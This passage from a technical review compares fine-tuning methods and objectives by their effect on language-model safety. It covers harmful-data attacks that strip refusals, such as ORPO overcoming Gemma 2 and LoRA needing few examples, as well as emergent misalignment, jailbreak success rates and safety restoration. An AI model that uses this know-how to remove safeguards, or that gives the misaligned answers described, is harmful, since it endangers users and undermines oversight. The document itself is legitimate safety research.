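Taraghi and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using only harmless data. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with LoRA, IA3, prompt-tuning and P-tuning. They left out full fine-tuning, so their results only compare these PEFT methods with one another and with the original models.

The training data came from two conversational datasets, with about 20,800 examples from each. UltraChat consists of dialogues generated with ChatGPT. UltraFeedback pairs each prompt with answers from several models, which GPT-4 has scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. There were six settings:

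| Objective | Dataset | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 1 |
| SFT | UltraChat | 0.00002 | 1 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |

They trained each combination three times. Gemma did not work with their DPO software, so they trained it only with the four SFT settings. This produced 264 fine-tuned models in total. They excluded ten that failed to produce valid probabilities and another 19 as outliers because they conversed so badly, leaving 235.

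Each model responded to the HEx-PHI requests at a temperature near zero, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the responses safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage labelled safe, and results are given as changes from the original model's score.

On average, fine-tuning lowered safety by 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but the methods differed. The median change in safety was positive for LoRA and IA3 and negative for prompt-tuning and P-tuning. In paired tests, IA3 was significantly safer than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA was significantly safer than P-tuning but not than prompt-tuning. The changes also varied less with IA3 (standard deviation 3.08 points) than with P-tuning (10.88 points).

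Taraghi and colleagues describe the safety gains from adapter-based methods as statistically significant. Their test results support this for IA3, but LoRA's gain over the original models narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.059). The evidence that LoRA is safer than P-tuning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is safer than the original models.

### The starting model changes the answer

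Before fine-tuning, the four models differed widely in safety. Llama-3-8B gave safe responses to 93.9% of the requests, Gemma to 92.1%, Qwen to 83.9%, and Mistral, which had no safety-specific training, to 55.2%.

Mistral's scores also varied most after fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 14.81 points, larger than that of any PEFT method. LoRA and IA3 often made Mistral safer, while P-tuning caused some of the largest losses in safety in the study. Qwen and Gemma stayed close to their original scores with the adapter-based methods but became less safe with P-tuning. Only Gemma had a significant average loss in safety. Llama-3-8B changed little with any method.

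Much of LoRA's average safety gain probably came from Mistral. After five epochs of SFT on UltraFeedback at the lower learning rate, LoRA raised safety by an average of 4.9 points across the four models, but Llama-3-8B had at most six points to gain, and Qwen and Gemma generally moved little. A model that rarely refuses can learn to refuse more often from well-behaved answers. The results suggest that LoRA on this kind of data roughly preserves the safety of a model that already refuses reliably.

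LoRA can still make a model much more harmful. It raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 25.2% in the Alpaca experiment, and Fraser and colleagues found large increases in compliance with harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning on both Alpaca and Dolly. Several differences could explain why Taraghi and colleagues got different results. They used a newer Llama model and, in four of their six settings, a learning rate one-fifth of that in the Llama 2 experiment. Their training answers may also have included refusals, whereas the Llama 2 experiment had removed safety-related examples. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

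*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* supports the view that the starting model matters. In tests on Gemma, Llama and Phi models, a small amount of LoRA training on non-adversarial data significantly altered how readily the models produced toxic text. In models that community contributors had fine-tuned, toxicity changed in ways that were hard to predict.

### Which harms increased

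Taraghi and colleagues found significant changes in five of the eleven HEx-PHI categories when they pooled all the fine-tuned models. Safety fell in four categories (child abuse content, fraud and deception, adult content, and privacy violations) and rose in the fifth, malware. A single response changes one model's score in a category by 3.3 points.

P-tuning lowered average safety in all eleven categories and prompt-tuning lowered it in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each improved it in six. Gemma became less safe in every category.

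The starting scores may explain part of this. Llama-3-8B, Gemma and Qwen all refused every request about child abuse content before fine-tuning, so their scores could not rise. Mistral began with a safety score of only 13.3% on malware, so it had much more room to improve. A fall from near 100% still matters to developers, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning weakens that kind of refusal in particular.

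### Coding data

To test fine-tuning for something other than conversation, the researchers repeated part of the study with CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding instructions and answers. They trained 96 more models using SFT at the lower learning rate for one or five epochs, again with three repeats. Safety fell significantly compared with the original models, and again fell most with the prompt-based methods.

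Overall safety did not differ significantly between coding runs and conversational runs matched on model, method and settings. The ranking of methods therefore does not seem specific to chat data. However, the coding models were not filtered for utility, so some may have been barely usable.

### Does the explanation hold?

Taraghi and colleagues suggest that adapter-based methods leave a model's alignment more intact, whereas trained prompts alter the input representation and may bypass the model's safeguards. This is plausible, but all four methods freeze the original weights, so "more intact" cannot refer to those weights.

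The researchers also varied the size of each method, training 84 more models with SFT on UltraFeedback for five epochs. The changes in safety, averaged over the four starting models, allow a partial test of the explanation:

| Method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt-tuning (20, 50, 100 trained vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
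| P-tuning (20, 50, 100 trained vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The evidence that trained vectors in the input weaken safeguards is mixed. Adding more vectors did more harm in prompt-tuning, but in P-tuning the large safety loss at 20 vectors became a small gain at 50 and 100. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that settings such as the number of vectors change the size of the effects without reversing the broad pattern. That is true of LoRA and prompt-tuning, but P-tuning with 50 or 100 vectors improved average safety more than IA3, which gained about one point. A warning against P-tuning on safety grounds should therefore specify the number of vectors.

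In the LoRA row, the higher-rank versions were safer, but this doesn't establish that a larger update is safer, because the researchers kept the constant α at 16 as they raised the rank r. This lowered α/r, the factor that multiplies the update, from 4 to 1. The higher-rank versions could therefore change in more directions but had a smaller multiplier, and the result doesn't show which difference made them safer.

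None of these safety differences between sizes was statistically significant, but each comparison included only four starting models, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect. The difference of nearly 18 points for P-tuning is large enough to justify repeating the comparison with more models.

The Llama 2 experiment also fits the explanation poorly. Prefix-tuning adds trained vectors throughout the network, yet its harmfulness rate on Alpaca was 24.8%, almost the same as LoRA's 25.2%. The division between adapter-based and prompt-based methods seems to hold for the four methods at the settings Taraghi and colleagues used in their main experiments, but it is not yet a general rule about where the trained parameters are.

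### Did the prompt-based methods damage the models?

Prompt-based training may also have made the models worse at conversation in general, including at refusing. The study measured utility by having GPT-4o rate answers to 100 held-out prompts from the relevant dataset. IA3 scored significantly higher in utility than prompt-tuning and P-tuning, and LoRA scored significantly higher than P-tuning. These are the same three pairs that differed significantly in safety. Among models trained with prompt-based methods, those with higher utility tended to be safer. For adapter-based methods, this correlation was weaker or negative.

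The excluded models support the same conclusion. The researchers removed 19 models for poor conversation, and 13 of these were prompt-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Two more prompt-tuned versions had already failed to produce valid probabilities. Six settings with three repeats each give 18 such models, so at most three remained in the analysis. There is therefore very little evidence from prompt-tuning for the finding that Llama-3-8B is stable with every method.

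Damage to a model could raise its measured harmfulness in two ways. The model might lose the ability to recognise a harmful request or phrase a refusal, and so comply. Or it might write confused text that the judge wrongly labels unsafe, as Llama Guard 3 did with single-letter answers. A second judge helps to distinguish these. Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the responses produced after SFT on UltraFeedback for five epochs at the lower learning rate. They told it to call a response unsafe if it would meaningfully help someone do harm, so gibberish should count as safe.

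| Method | Unsafe according to Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| IA3 | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Prompt-tuning | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| P-tuning | 34.1% | 32.5% |

The order is the same for both judges. The gap between P-tuning and IA3 shrinks from 16.3 points to 11.4, so the choice of judge may have exaggerated it somewhat, but most of the gap remains. It is therefore unlikely that the gap is mainly due to Llama Guard misclassifying confused text.

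The published figures also give a rough idea of how safe the excluded models were. The original models gave unsafe responses to 18.7% of requests on average. In the main analysis, prompt-tuning in this setting lowered safety by 6.3 points, implying an unsafe rate of about 25% among the models that were kept. The comparison of judges used all 12 prompt-tuned models and found a rate of 28.8%. The difference probably comes from the excluded models. If so, the versions that conversed worst were also among the least safe, and GPT-4.1 largely agreed that their responses were harmful.

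The most likely explanation is that prompt-based training at these settings damaged the models, and that the damage included a real loss of refusals. This is an inference from figures that the researchers published for other purposes. A direct test would compare the methods at equal utility, or check whether the prompt-tuned models that still converse well also refuse harmful requests.

The damage may also be due more to the settings than to the methods. Soft prompts are hard to train on models of this size. Taraghi and colleagues used the same two learning rates for every method and mostly kept their software's default settings.

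### Did IA3 learn anything?

IA3 had the most consistent safety scores in the study, but a method that barely changes a model will also mostly preserve its refusals.

There are good reasons to suspect that it matters which parameters are trained. In the five-epoch setting, IA3 changed average safety by just under one point. On BBQ-Lite, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, IA3's average change was 0.000 on all four fairness measures. LoRA at rank 4 lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on the questions where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information.

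The learning rate may be the reason. IA3's entries all start at 1, and an optimiser such as Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 0.00002, even 5,000 steps in the same direction would move an entry only from 1 to about 1.1, and training rarely moves an entry in one direction for that long.

Moving the trained vectors so that they scaled the keys instead of the queries reduced the average safety gain only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.91 points, though the fairness scores became less stable.

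The utility test does not show whether IA3 learned from the data, because all four original models could already hold a conversation. A model that learned nothing would score about as well as before. A better test would train the models on a task they could not do at the start, then compare safety among the methods that succeeded. Without such a test of IA3, this study is weak evidence that a developer could use IA3 for a demanding task and keep the same level of safety.

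### Narrow harmful data and broad misbehaviour

The experiments so far tested whether a model complies with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour that no user asked for. After training on harmful examples from one narrow field, such as code with security flaws, a model may give hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

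Emergent misalignment occurs with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, was also enough.

Both methods can cause the problem, but they may cause it to different degrees. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares them on Qwen2.5-32B using the same data, prompt format, batch size and number of steps. One dataset contains 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, and another contains about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice. Each has a matching set of good answers as a control.

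They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, many times each. The table shows the percentage of all responses that a judge rated both coherent and misaligned, for the instruction-tuned version of the model.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (four seeds) | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Bad medical advice (one run) | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice (one run) | 0.25% | 1.00% |

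When trained on insecure code, the LoRA model was ten times as likely as the fully fine-tuned model to produce a misaligned response. The LoRA model was also clearly worse than its control, which was trained on secure code, but the fully fine-tuned model was not clearly worse than its own control. When the training data was bad medical advice, the two methods led to similar rates of misaligned responses.

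Drake and Eberstadt tested several other possible explanations for the coding result. The main runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, so the researchers trained LoRA again at the higher rate with the same software. The retrained LoRA model still gave 3.50% misaligned responses, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also ended with a higher training loss than LoRA, so the difference was not due to full fine-tuning having trained further.

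The fully fine-tuned models also tended to answer ordinary questions with code, which could have hidden misalignment that would have shown up in prose. For a coding version of the same model, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of answers in prose from 26% to about 90%, but no more than 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

The result varied between runs. Four of the five LoRA runs on the instruction-tuned model produced emergent misalignment, but the fifth gave the same 0.12% as its control, so that run alone would have shown no difference between the methods.

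Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to the combination of how much freedom the method has to change the model and "representational distance", which concerns how the model encodes the training data internally. Full fine-tuning may have enough freedom to learn the coding flaws as a separate habit, whereas LoRA may draw on a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. Across four harmful datasets, broad misalignment did not rise steadily with how explicitly harmful the content was, so they rejected the simpler explanation that bad medical advice has broader effects because it is openly harmful, while the flaws in the coding answers are unstated.

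### Higher rank, opposite results

If giving fine-tuning more freedom to change the model limits the spread of misbehaviour, LoRA should become safer as its rank rises. It did when the training data was insecure code, with the rate of misaligned responses falling from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. These figures come from one seed at one learning rate, but rank 1 was also worse than rank 64 at other learning rates wherever both had learned the task. The smaller 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed no such trend, and their rates stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

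Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found the reverse, that misalignment rose with rank. They trained Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts both images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about them. They tested it with questions about unrelated images. A judge scored the misalignment of each response from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three responses to each question. The average score rose from 39.1 at rank 8 to 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256. On questions without images, it rose from 1.2 at rank 8 to 41.2 at rank 128.

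One study counted misaligned responses, while the other averaged their severity. They also used different models, and Gulati and Raval's learning rate was 20 times as high as the one in Drake and Eberstadt's main rank comparison. The difference in data may matter most, because a higher rank may help a model learn the racist answers better but let a model trained on insecure code confine the flaw to its code. Testing both datasets at several ranks on one model would show whether this explanation is right.

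The test questions may matter too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 12 sets of harmful answers. Each set combined a subject (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary.

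Drake and Eberstadt trained their models on a coding task but tested them on eight general questions that had little to do with coding. The fully fine-tuned models scored well on these questions, but a model that answers general questions safely can still write insecure code.

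## Does it matter which training objective is used?

Most experiments on fine-tuning and safety use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples. A developer can also train the same parameters to prefer one answer to another, to earn a reward, or to learn a task while staying close to the original model. The choice can greatly affect how harmful the model becomes, but results differ between comparisons. ORPO was the most damaging of six methods in one comparison and among the safest in another.

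### How DPO and ORPO differ from SFT

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt x: a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. DPO also uses a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model before training. Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)])

where p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the reference model, and β is a positive constant. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each ratio shows how much more or less likely an answer has become since the start, and the loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

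The DPO loss depends only on how much training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If β is 0.1 and training halves the probability of the preferred answer but cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. DPO can therefore teach a model what to avoid without teaching it what to say instead. SFT has the opposite limitation because it trains only on the preferred answer.

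ORPO combines the two and needs no reference model:

L = L_SFT(y⁺) − λ log σ(log[odds(y⁺)/odds(y⁻)])

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the probability the model assigns it. The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred answer. The second term, weighted by λ, is large when the rejected answer is more likely than the preferred one. In the example above, halving the probability of the preferred answer would raise the first term.

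### KL regularisation and inoculation prompting

KL regularisation keeps the imitation term and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

L = L_SFT + λ D(p‖p₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. The penalty applies to the training prompts, so if the data contain no harmful requests, it only indirectly limits how the model responds to such requests.

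Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the SFT loss. The developer adds an explicit request for bad behaviour, such as faulty reasoning, to some of the training prompts. The developer hopes that the model will associate any bad behaviour it learns with this request, and so behave well on users' prompts, which don't include it.

### Six methods on harmful data

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four safety-aligned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four methods used SFT with different trainable parameters (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3). The other two, DPO and ORPO, trained LoRA matrices of the same rank as in the LoRA runs, so these three methods differ mainly in their objective. The training data consisted of 390 questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. SFT used only the harmful answers,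 while DPO and ORPO trained the models to prefer the harmful answer to the refusal.

The researchers tested every model on 1,900 unsafe questions from four public benchmarks. Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o-mini judged every response by majority vote. Their majority verdict matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 responses. The table gives the harmfulness rates, including those for full fine-tuning with SFT, which the researchers added as a check.

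| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.1% | 53.1% | 24.8% | 2.2% | 28.8% |
| LoRA | 73.6% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 8.9% | 59.0% |
| QLoRA | 68.2% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 10.9% | 54.6% |
| AdaLoRA | 75.9% | 72.6% | 49.3% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| IA3 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 36.0% |
| DPO | 41.5% | 59.6% | 42.7% | 22.6% | 41.6% |
| ORPO | 75.8% | 77.4% | 68.9% | 79.6% | 75.4% |
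| Full fine-tuning (SFT) | 73.7% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 51.3% | 71.1% |

ORPO has the highest average, but only because of Gemma 2. On the other three models, full fine-tuning averaged 77.7%, LoRA 75.7% and ORPO 74.1%. LoRA and ORPO are too close to rank. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated fine-tuning runs on harmless data with three seeds each and found that changing only the seed typically moved compliance with harmful requests by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

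The difference on Gemma 2 is far too large to be noise of that kind. SFT with LoRA raised its harmfulness rate by 7 points, while ORPO raised it by 77 with the same number of trainable parameters. ORPO also raised it more than full fine-tuning did. On a second set of harmful data, with 100 examples, ORPO was again the only one of the six methods to overcome Gemma 2's refusals, raising the rate to 54%. For a model with strong safeguards, the objective can therefore matter more than the number of parameters. Gemma 2 was the only such model in the study, so it is unclear whether this holds for others.

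The paper describes DPO inconsistently. It puts DPO in a second tier with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, with averages from 48% to 59%, but elsewhere calls it largely ineffective. The exact figures fit the second description. DPO averaged 41.6%, closer to IA3 than to AdaLoRA, and it did less harm to Llama 3.1 than IA3 did.

Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate for the SFT methods that was nearly seven times the rate for DPO and ORPO, which complicates these comparisons. DPO might have done more damage at a higher rate. However, a larger step size cannot explain ORPO's effect on Gemma 2, which occurred at the lower rate.

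The same confound affects the finding that LoRA needed the least data. With one example per category (13 in total), LoRA sharply raised the harmfulness of every model except Gemma 2, and its effect levelled off at about five per category. ORPO's effect grew more gradually with the number of examples but ended higher, while DPO and IA3 had little effect at any amount of data. A method that takes larger steps will usually need fewer examples, so the comparison does not show that imitation is inherently the quickest way to remove refusals.

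Most of the models kept their general abilities. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks was 74.7% before fine-tuning, 73.6% after ORPO and 68.5% after LoRA. Part of LoRA's drop came from formatting, as more than a fifth of Llama 3.1's answers on one benchmark no longer followed the required format. DPO appeared to raise accuracy by a percentage point, but nearly all of that gain came from the mathematics scores. Those scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had only 64 questions.

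The objective had less influence on which kinds of harm increased. Once a method had removed most of a model's refusals, the model tended to be unsafe in the same categories regardless of the method or starting model. Using a different training set changed which categories these were. In the main dataset, the categories with the most uniform answers, such as malware, also tended to show the most harm.

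### Restoring safety

Zhang and colleagues then trained the damaged versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to be safe again, using samples of two public preference datasets. DPO was the best method for restoring safeguards, although it had been one of the weakest for removing them. It worked less well on versions of Llama 3.1 damaged by LoRA or QLoRA. It also noticeably reduced Llama's general ability, while Gemma 2 kept its abilities better.

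Safety training sometimes made models more harmful. Most of the methods had barely changed Gemma 2, and further safety training of these still-safe versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO increased their harmfulness. This may be because a preferred answer in these datasets only has to be better than the rejected one, so it can still be less cautious than what Gemma 2 would have said. SFT and ORPO train the model to imitate that answer directly, while DPO trains it only on the difference between the two.

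The researchers' explanation for the asymmetry also starts with the data. In the harmful dataset, the rejected answers are templated refusals, so the signal is clear and consistent. ORPO and DPO both make these refusals less likely, but only ORPO also trains the model directly to imitate the harmful answers. In the safety datasets, the answers are varied, and the preferred and rejected ones differ only in degree. The researchers argue that imitation then overfits to the wording of the training answers, whereas learning from comparisons, as DPO does, generalises better to new prompts.

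Safety recovered better when the researchers used ORPO to train on their own harmful dataset, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, than when they used either public dataset. This supports the emphasis on data and shows that ORPO can restore refusals if the training pairs clearly favour them. However, the model had just trained on the same questions, so familiarity with them may have helped as well as, or instead of, the clearer pairs.

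To look for a mechanism, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers to show which words are most likely at each layer. They asked several versions of Gemma 2 how to hurt someone. In both the original model and the LoRA version, the most likely words at layers 27 to 42 were words of apology. After DPO, they were hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". After ORPO, words connected with the violent act appeared from layer 30 onwards.

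This pattern fits the two losses well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ORPO reconfigures the model's internal processing rather than merely suppressing refusals, but one question is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The logit lens also shows only what each layer favours, so it can't identify which layers cause the final response.

Finally, they put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful training followed by safety training, using ORPO throughout. With the better of the two public datasets, harmful training tended to become slightly less effective each round, and safety training left the model slightly less safe each time. With the other dataset, the first safety training lowered harmfulness only from 74% to 63%, and in later rounds harmfulness stayed near 77% after both harmful and safety training. General ability declined modestly. Even when safety training used the same pairs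 as harmful training with the preferences swapped, the model did not return to its earlier state. These runs cover one model and one objective, so it is unknown whether DPO would have had smaller lasting effects.

### Six objectives on harmless data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, studied ordinary tasks instead. They compared SFT, DPO, ORPO, KL regularisation, inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning, which puts a learned control marker (such as one meaning "safe") before each prompt during training and use. Every run used LoRA with the same rank, learning rate and batch size. The training data covered school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice, and ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

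They measured safety by attack success, the share of harmful requests that succeed when wrapped in one of five jailbreak prompts, such as a role-play or a request to translate first. A model that does well on plain harmful requests can still do badly on this test, so the percentages are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, attack success rates barely differed between objectives up to 50,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. The paper shows the other objectives' results at 800,000 tokens as curves. It describes attack success as rising most steeply with SFT and DPO, and more slowly with KL regularisation, which produced smaller gains in mathematics.

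On these figures, inoculation prompting looks like the better bargain, since it gave 13.5 points more accuracy for a 0.6-point difference in attack success. But the averages over all training budgets and all five jailbreaks give a less favourable picture of it:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
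| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL regularisation | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals are ±1.0 to ±1.9 points, wide enough to cover all the differences between objectives on the engineering, legal and cybersecurity data. On the mathematics data (GSM8K), ORPO is lowest, about two standard errors below SFT. KL regularisation is highest and inoculation prompting is also above SFT, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both limit the growth in vulnerability. The paper's clearest curves come from a single jailbreak, so the ranking may depend on the attack. There is reasonable evidence that ORPO did well on GSM8K, but only weak evidence for the other rankings.

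The choice of data may have kept the differences between objectives small. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all seven chat models it tested with LoRA, whereas task data such as GSM8K mostly changed them by only a few points. Comparing objectives on Alpaca might show larger differences, because there would be more damage to prevent.

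Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompting works because the model sees openly bad requests during training and so doesn't learn to satisfy every prompt. The answers in GSM8K are correct, and if they stayed correct when the prompt asked for a logical fallacy, the model was in effect learning to ignore bad instructions. That would be useful against jailbreaks, but the method was originally meant to contain bad behaviour in the data.

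The researchers also asked the models personality questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Answers matching these traits became more common mainly at 400,000 tokens or more. The increase was largest with SFT and also clear with DPO and inoculation prompting, while ORPO and KL regularisation produced no statistically significant change. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias changed little with most objectives. An objective can therefore do well on jailbreaks but poorly on personality questions, although questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of how a model will act.

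### Why ORPO's ranking reverses

In both studies, ORPO moved the model towards the answers that the training pairs favoured. Zhang and colleagues used harmful data, with the harmful answer preferred and the refusal rejected, and found ORPO the most damaging of the six PEFT methods. ORPO was one of the safest objectives when Vennemeyer and colleagues trained on harmless data, where they had deliberately made unsafe answers the rejected ones.

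ORPO's good result on GSM8K does not show that its objective protects refusals by itself, because ORPO received examples of unsafe answers to avoid and SFT did not. A fairer test would also give SFT some safe answers to harmful requests. However, these examples cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also received unsafe rejected answers and did no better than SFT on GSM8K. Combining imitation and preference learning may matter, as it seemed to in the attack on Gemma 2.

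Most developers who use preference data are not trying to make a model more or less safe. Taraghi and colleagues tested this situation with UltraFeedback's general quality ratings and found no consistent difference in safety between SFT and DPO. That fits the idea that the content of preference pairs affects safety more than whether training uses pairs.

Training on ordinary preferences can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. DPO lowered an SFT model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.1 points overall, with little variation across three seeds. The rate fell by 1.6 points on the blunt requests in AdvBench and by 15.5 points on the unsafe requests in XSTest. It fell by 6.8 points overall for a similar model that had been trained on safety-related text late in pre-training.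 DPO may have weakened refusals because voters tend to prefer an answer to a refusal, which would make the preference pairs favour compliance unintentionally.

### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D(p‖p₀)

where r is the reward for the model's answer y and the second term is the same KL penalty as before. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the popular algorithm GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers that beat the average become more likely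 and the others less likely.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets to compare SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Relative to the starting models, the average harmfulness rate fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

This comparison was not controlled. The two SFT models were public models that other groups had trained on different data. The reinforcement learning models had several different starting points, and those with little safety training account for much of the apparent improvement. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets, harmfulness fell in the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had started at 62.6%, and rose in the other four. The fairest comparison is between versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started at 9.9% on BeaverTails.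 Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.7%, a smaller increase than in the two SFT models, which reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. The ideal solution to the objective keeps the original model's possible ways of answering but reweights them:

p*(r|x) ∝ p₀(r|x) exp(g(r)/β)

where, in this formula, r is a way of answering and g(r) is its chance of earning the reward. If that chance is unrelated to whether r is safe, the reweighting leaves the overall safety rate unchanged. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. It also describes an ideal solution for each prompt, whereas in a real network, training on mathematics can change the responses to quite different prompts.

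A better-controlled experiment comes from Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained the same Llama and Qwen models on the same three tasks with SFT and with GRPO: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the tasks they had not trained on, which included two safety tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, were:

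| Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO usually learned the task at least as well and lost almost no performance on other tasks. The paper doesn't report a separate safety score, but two of the five tasks in each average are safety tests. A 10-point drop on both would have lowered the average by 4 points unless other abilities had improved. A large loss of safety is therefore unlikely in the MMLU and Countdown runs, but a small one is possible.

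Chen and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's group comparison caused similarly little forgetting. They credit on-policy data, meaning answers that the model writes during training. SFT on answers that the original model had written in advance still caused severe forgetting, but SFT on answers that the model wrote anew at the start of each epoch caused little or none. The benefit thus seems to come more from training on the model's own current answers than from the reward, so developers who use SFT could get some of it too.

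*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It also tested SimPO, a preference objective that, like DPO, learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers. At the same accuracy on a science task, SimPO and SFT both moved the model further from its original behaviour than the two on-policy methods did, so using rejected answers was not enough to keep the model close to where it started. The paper argues that this distance, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicts forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between this distance and forgetting in their own experiments.

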